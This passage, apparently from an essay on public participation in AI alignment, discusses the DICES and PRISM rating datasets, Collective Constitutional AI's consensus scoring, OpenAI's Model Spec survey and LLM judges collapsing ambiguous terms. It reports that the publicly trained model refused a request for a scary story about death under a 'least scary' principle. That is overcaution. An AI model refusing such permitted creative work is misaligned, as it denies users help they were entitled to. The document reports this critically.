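Two datasets from the following years recorded who had given each rating. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), 123 people in the United States judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. Most projects use three to five raters per item. The researchers aimed for equal numbers across age and ethnic groups, so the pool was diverse but not representative. White people made up about a quarter of the final raters, a much smaller share than in the US population. By balancing the groups, the researchers had already chosen how much weight each group's judgments would get.

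They also removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work. Even raters whose opinions are the standard need some checks, because careless answers don't reflect anyone's opinion. But the checks must not exclude people for what they think. Some of the 19 had worked suspiciously fast, which is a fair sign of inattention whatever a rater's opinions. Others had given every conversation the same label. That usually means carelessness too, but removing such raters would also exclude someone who sincerely believed that nothing the chatbot said could make a conversation unsafe.

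In-house safety experts had written gold labels for the same conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" where the crowd chose "safe" on 30% of the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. A rater who always sided with the crowd would match 66% of the gold labels, below the 75% that OpenAI had wanted from its labelers.

The gap doesn't show that either side was wrong. Experts may notice dangers that others miss, or they may be applying company policy. The gap also depends on how the researchers counted. Under majority vote, a conversation counts as safe even if 45 of the 104 remaining raters considered it unsafe. If a third of the raters had been enough to make it unsafe, the crowd would have looked more cautious.

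Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, went further by letting people choose what to talk about, encouraging them to raise topics that mattered to them or divided their communities. The 1,500 participants, recruited from 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the replies without any guidelines on what makes a reply good. Samples of about 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States roughly matched the census. These samples improved representation within the two countries but made up about 40% of all participants. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample as a whole still leans White, Western and educated, and includes only English speakers.

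Participants in PRISM agreed strongly that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful. They disagreed widely about whether it was important for a model to align with values at all, and their average rating of its importance was 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. A developer that used PRISM to build a model that shares its users' values would settle a question on which those users were divided. PRISM ratings can also be unstable, so not every difference between people reflects a settled view.

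Each participant also wrote a short "constitution" describing how an AI should behave. *PRISM-X* (2026) builds on these profiles to study models fine-tuned for individual users. Fine-tuning this way makes each person's judgment the standard for their own chatbot.

The people who took part in DICES and PRISM supplied data but gained no power to make decisions. Whoever trains a model on either dataset decides which ratings to use and how to weigh them.

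### Letting the public write the rules

Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human ratings with written principles. A model compares two replies according to a principle such as "choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices guide the training. Anthropic wrote the original principles itself. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tested whether the public could write them instead. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and worked in these steps:

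1. They recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly matching the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and those they considered irrelevant, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by how well both groups liked it.
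5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as 75 principles.
6. They trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own.

The score in the fourth step is called group-aware consensus. It multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

consensus = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

A statement needed a score of 0.723 to be included in the public's constitution. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with it, it scored 0.72 and just missed. The researchers had set the cut-off so that the constitution would contain 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

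*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is still a kind of majority rule. The score partly addresses this, since a large group that dislikes a statement can block it. But it protects only the groups the software finds. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of each of two groups and rejects a statement that everyone else accepts. The score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the statement gets in.

Consensus also leaves some of the hardest questions unanswered. Neither a statement putting the common good above individual rights nor one putting individual liberty above collective welfare won enough agreement to be included. The final constitution asks for truthful, friendly and respectful replies, but it gives no guidance on what to do when principles conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

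The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But on survey questions about politics, its answers resembled Americans' opinions slightly less than the other model's did, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for an impartial assistant, which is different from one that shares their views, and a developer that wants to "reflect the public" has to know which of the two it means.

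Voting on general principles can also have effects that voters didn't foresee. One principle was to choose the response that is "least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles told one. People who want a chatbot not to frighten anyone may still be happy for it to tell a ghost story on request. The researchers suggest showing participants examples of a model's behavior before they vote.

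The project gave the public only partial authority over the principles. It excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because they had produced poor data in earlier trials. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so this rule may have excluded many people. The researchers also decided what was irrelevant, where to put the cut-off and how to word the principles. They published their choices and data so others can check their work, but the participants never approved the final text. The paper describes no commitment by Anthropic to use that text in a product.

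### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which opinions might differ. They ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained their choices, but did not read the Spec. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies by applying the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

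The 80% is weaker evidence of public support for the Spec than it seems. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Its rankings might therefore match people's fairly often whatever the Spec contained. OpenAI could test this by giving the model no Spec, or one with some rules reversed, and measuring how far agreement falls. An average is also weak evidence about agreement on the contested topics, where public input matters most.

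Researchers and AI models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules. The company had reasons to keep this control. Participants had judged single replies, without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule could help someone manipulate voters on a large scale. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

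In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence about what people want, and OpenAI kept the authority. The announcement discloses the internal review, so this is not a serious case of misattribution. However, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such exercises as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That overstates the public's role, which is influence rather than control, because the company can decline the survey's results.

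### When an AI judge settles the meaning

Models increasingly apply the rules, whoever writes them. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this moves part of the decision to the model without anyone noticing. They use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a language model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people normally settle what the term means.

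In 2023, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. Some passages in the Bible could count, depending on what "depict" means. A librarian who removed the Bible would have to defend that interpretation to parents and the school board. ChatGPT's yes or no also depends on an interpretation of "depict", but it looks like a fact about the book.

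People often settle the meaning of disputed words, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to worry more when a model does it. The same model may make the choice in a huge number of cases, users tend to accept its confident answer as final, and there is usually no named person to challenge or procedure for appeal.

The problem also affects the judges developers use to evaluate their models. OpenAI tests ChatGPT for political bias with a model that follows a detailed rubric, with terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People with different politics disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate. The score depends on which ones the judge treats as legitimate, but it doesn't show readers which ones those are.

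Agreement among judges can hide the fact that their interpretation is debatable. In research that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, several models applied Anthropic's principles to the same situations and disagreed about what would benefit humanity in 85% of them. The researchers who ran that experiment wanted to refine the rules until the models agreed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think this could make matters worse, because the models might all adopt one debatable reading, and their agreement would then look like proof that it was correct.

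The same difficulty applies to a constitution written by the public. One principle in *Collective Constitutional AI* is that the model should choose the "most worthwhile" response. Participants could all vote for this principle while meaning different things by it, and the effect of their votes would then depend on how the model interprets it. Coyne describes the model in such a system as extending the judgment of the people who wrote the principles, which is true only if the model interprets the words as those people did.

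*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure how often any of this happens or how much harm it does, but it suggests some practical remedies. One is for a developer to give a judge several paraphrases of the same rule and send the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This would catch cases where the model's verdict changes with the wording, but not those where it gives the same debatable verdict every time. To find those, the developer needs people who read the rule differently.

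Judges can also report a disagreement instead of resolving it. For the remark that half of the raters accepted, a judge could report that about 60% of one group and 10% of the other would accept it. A person who can explain the choice and answer for it would then decide how much weight each group gets.
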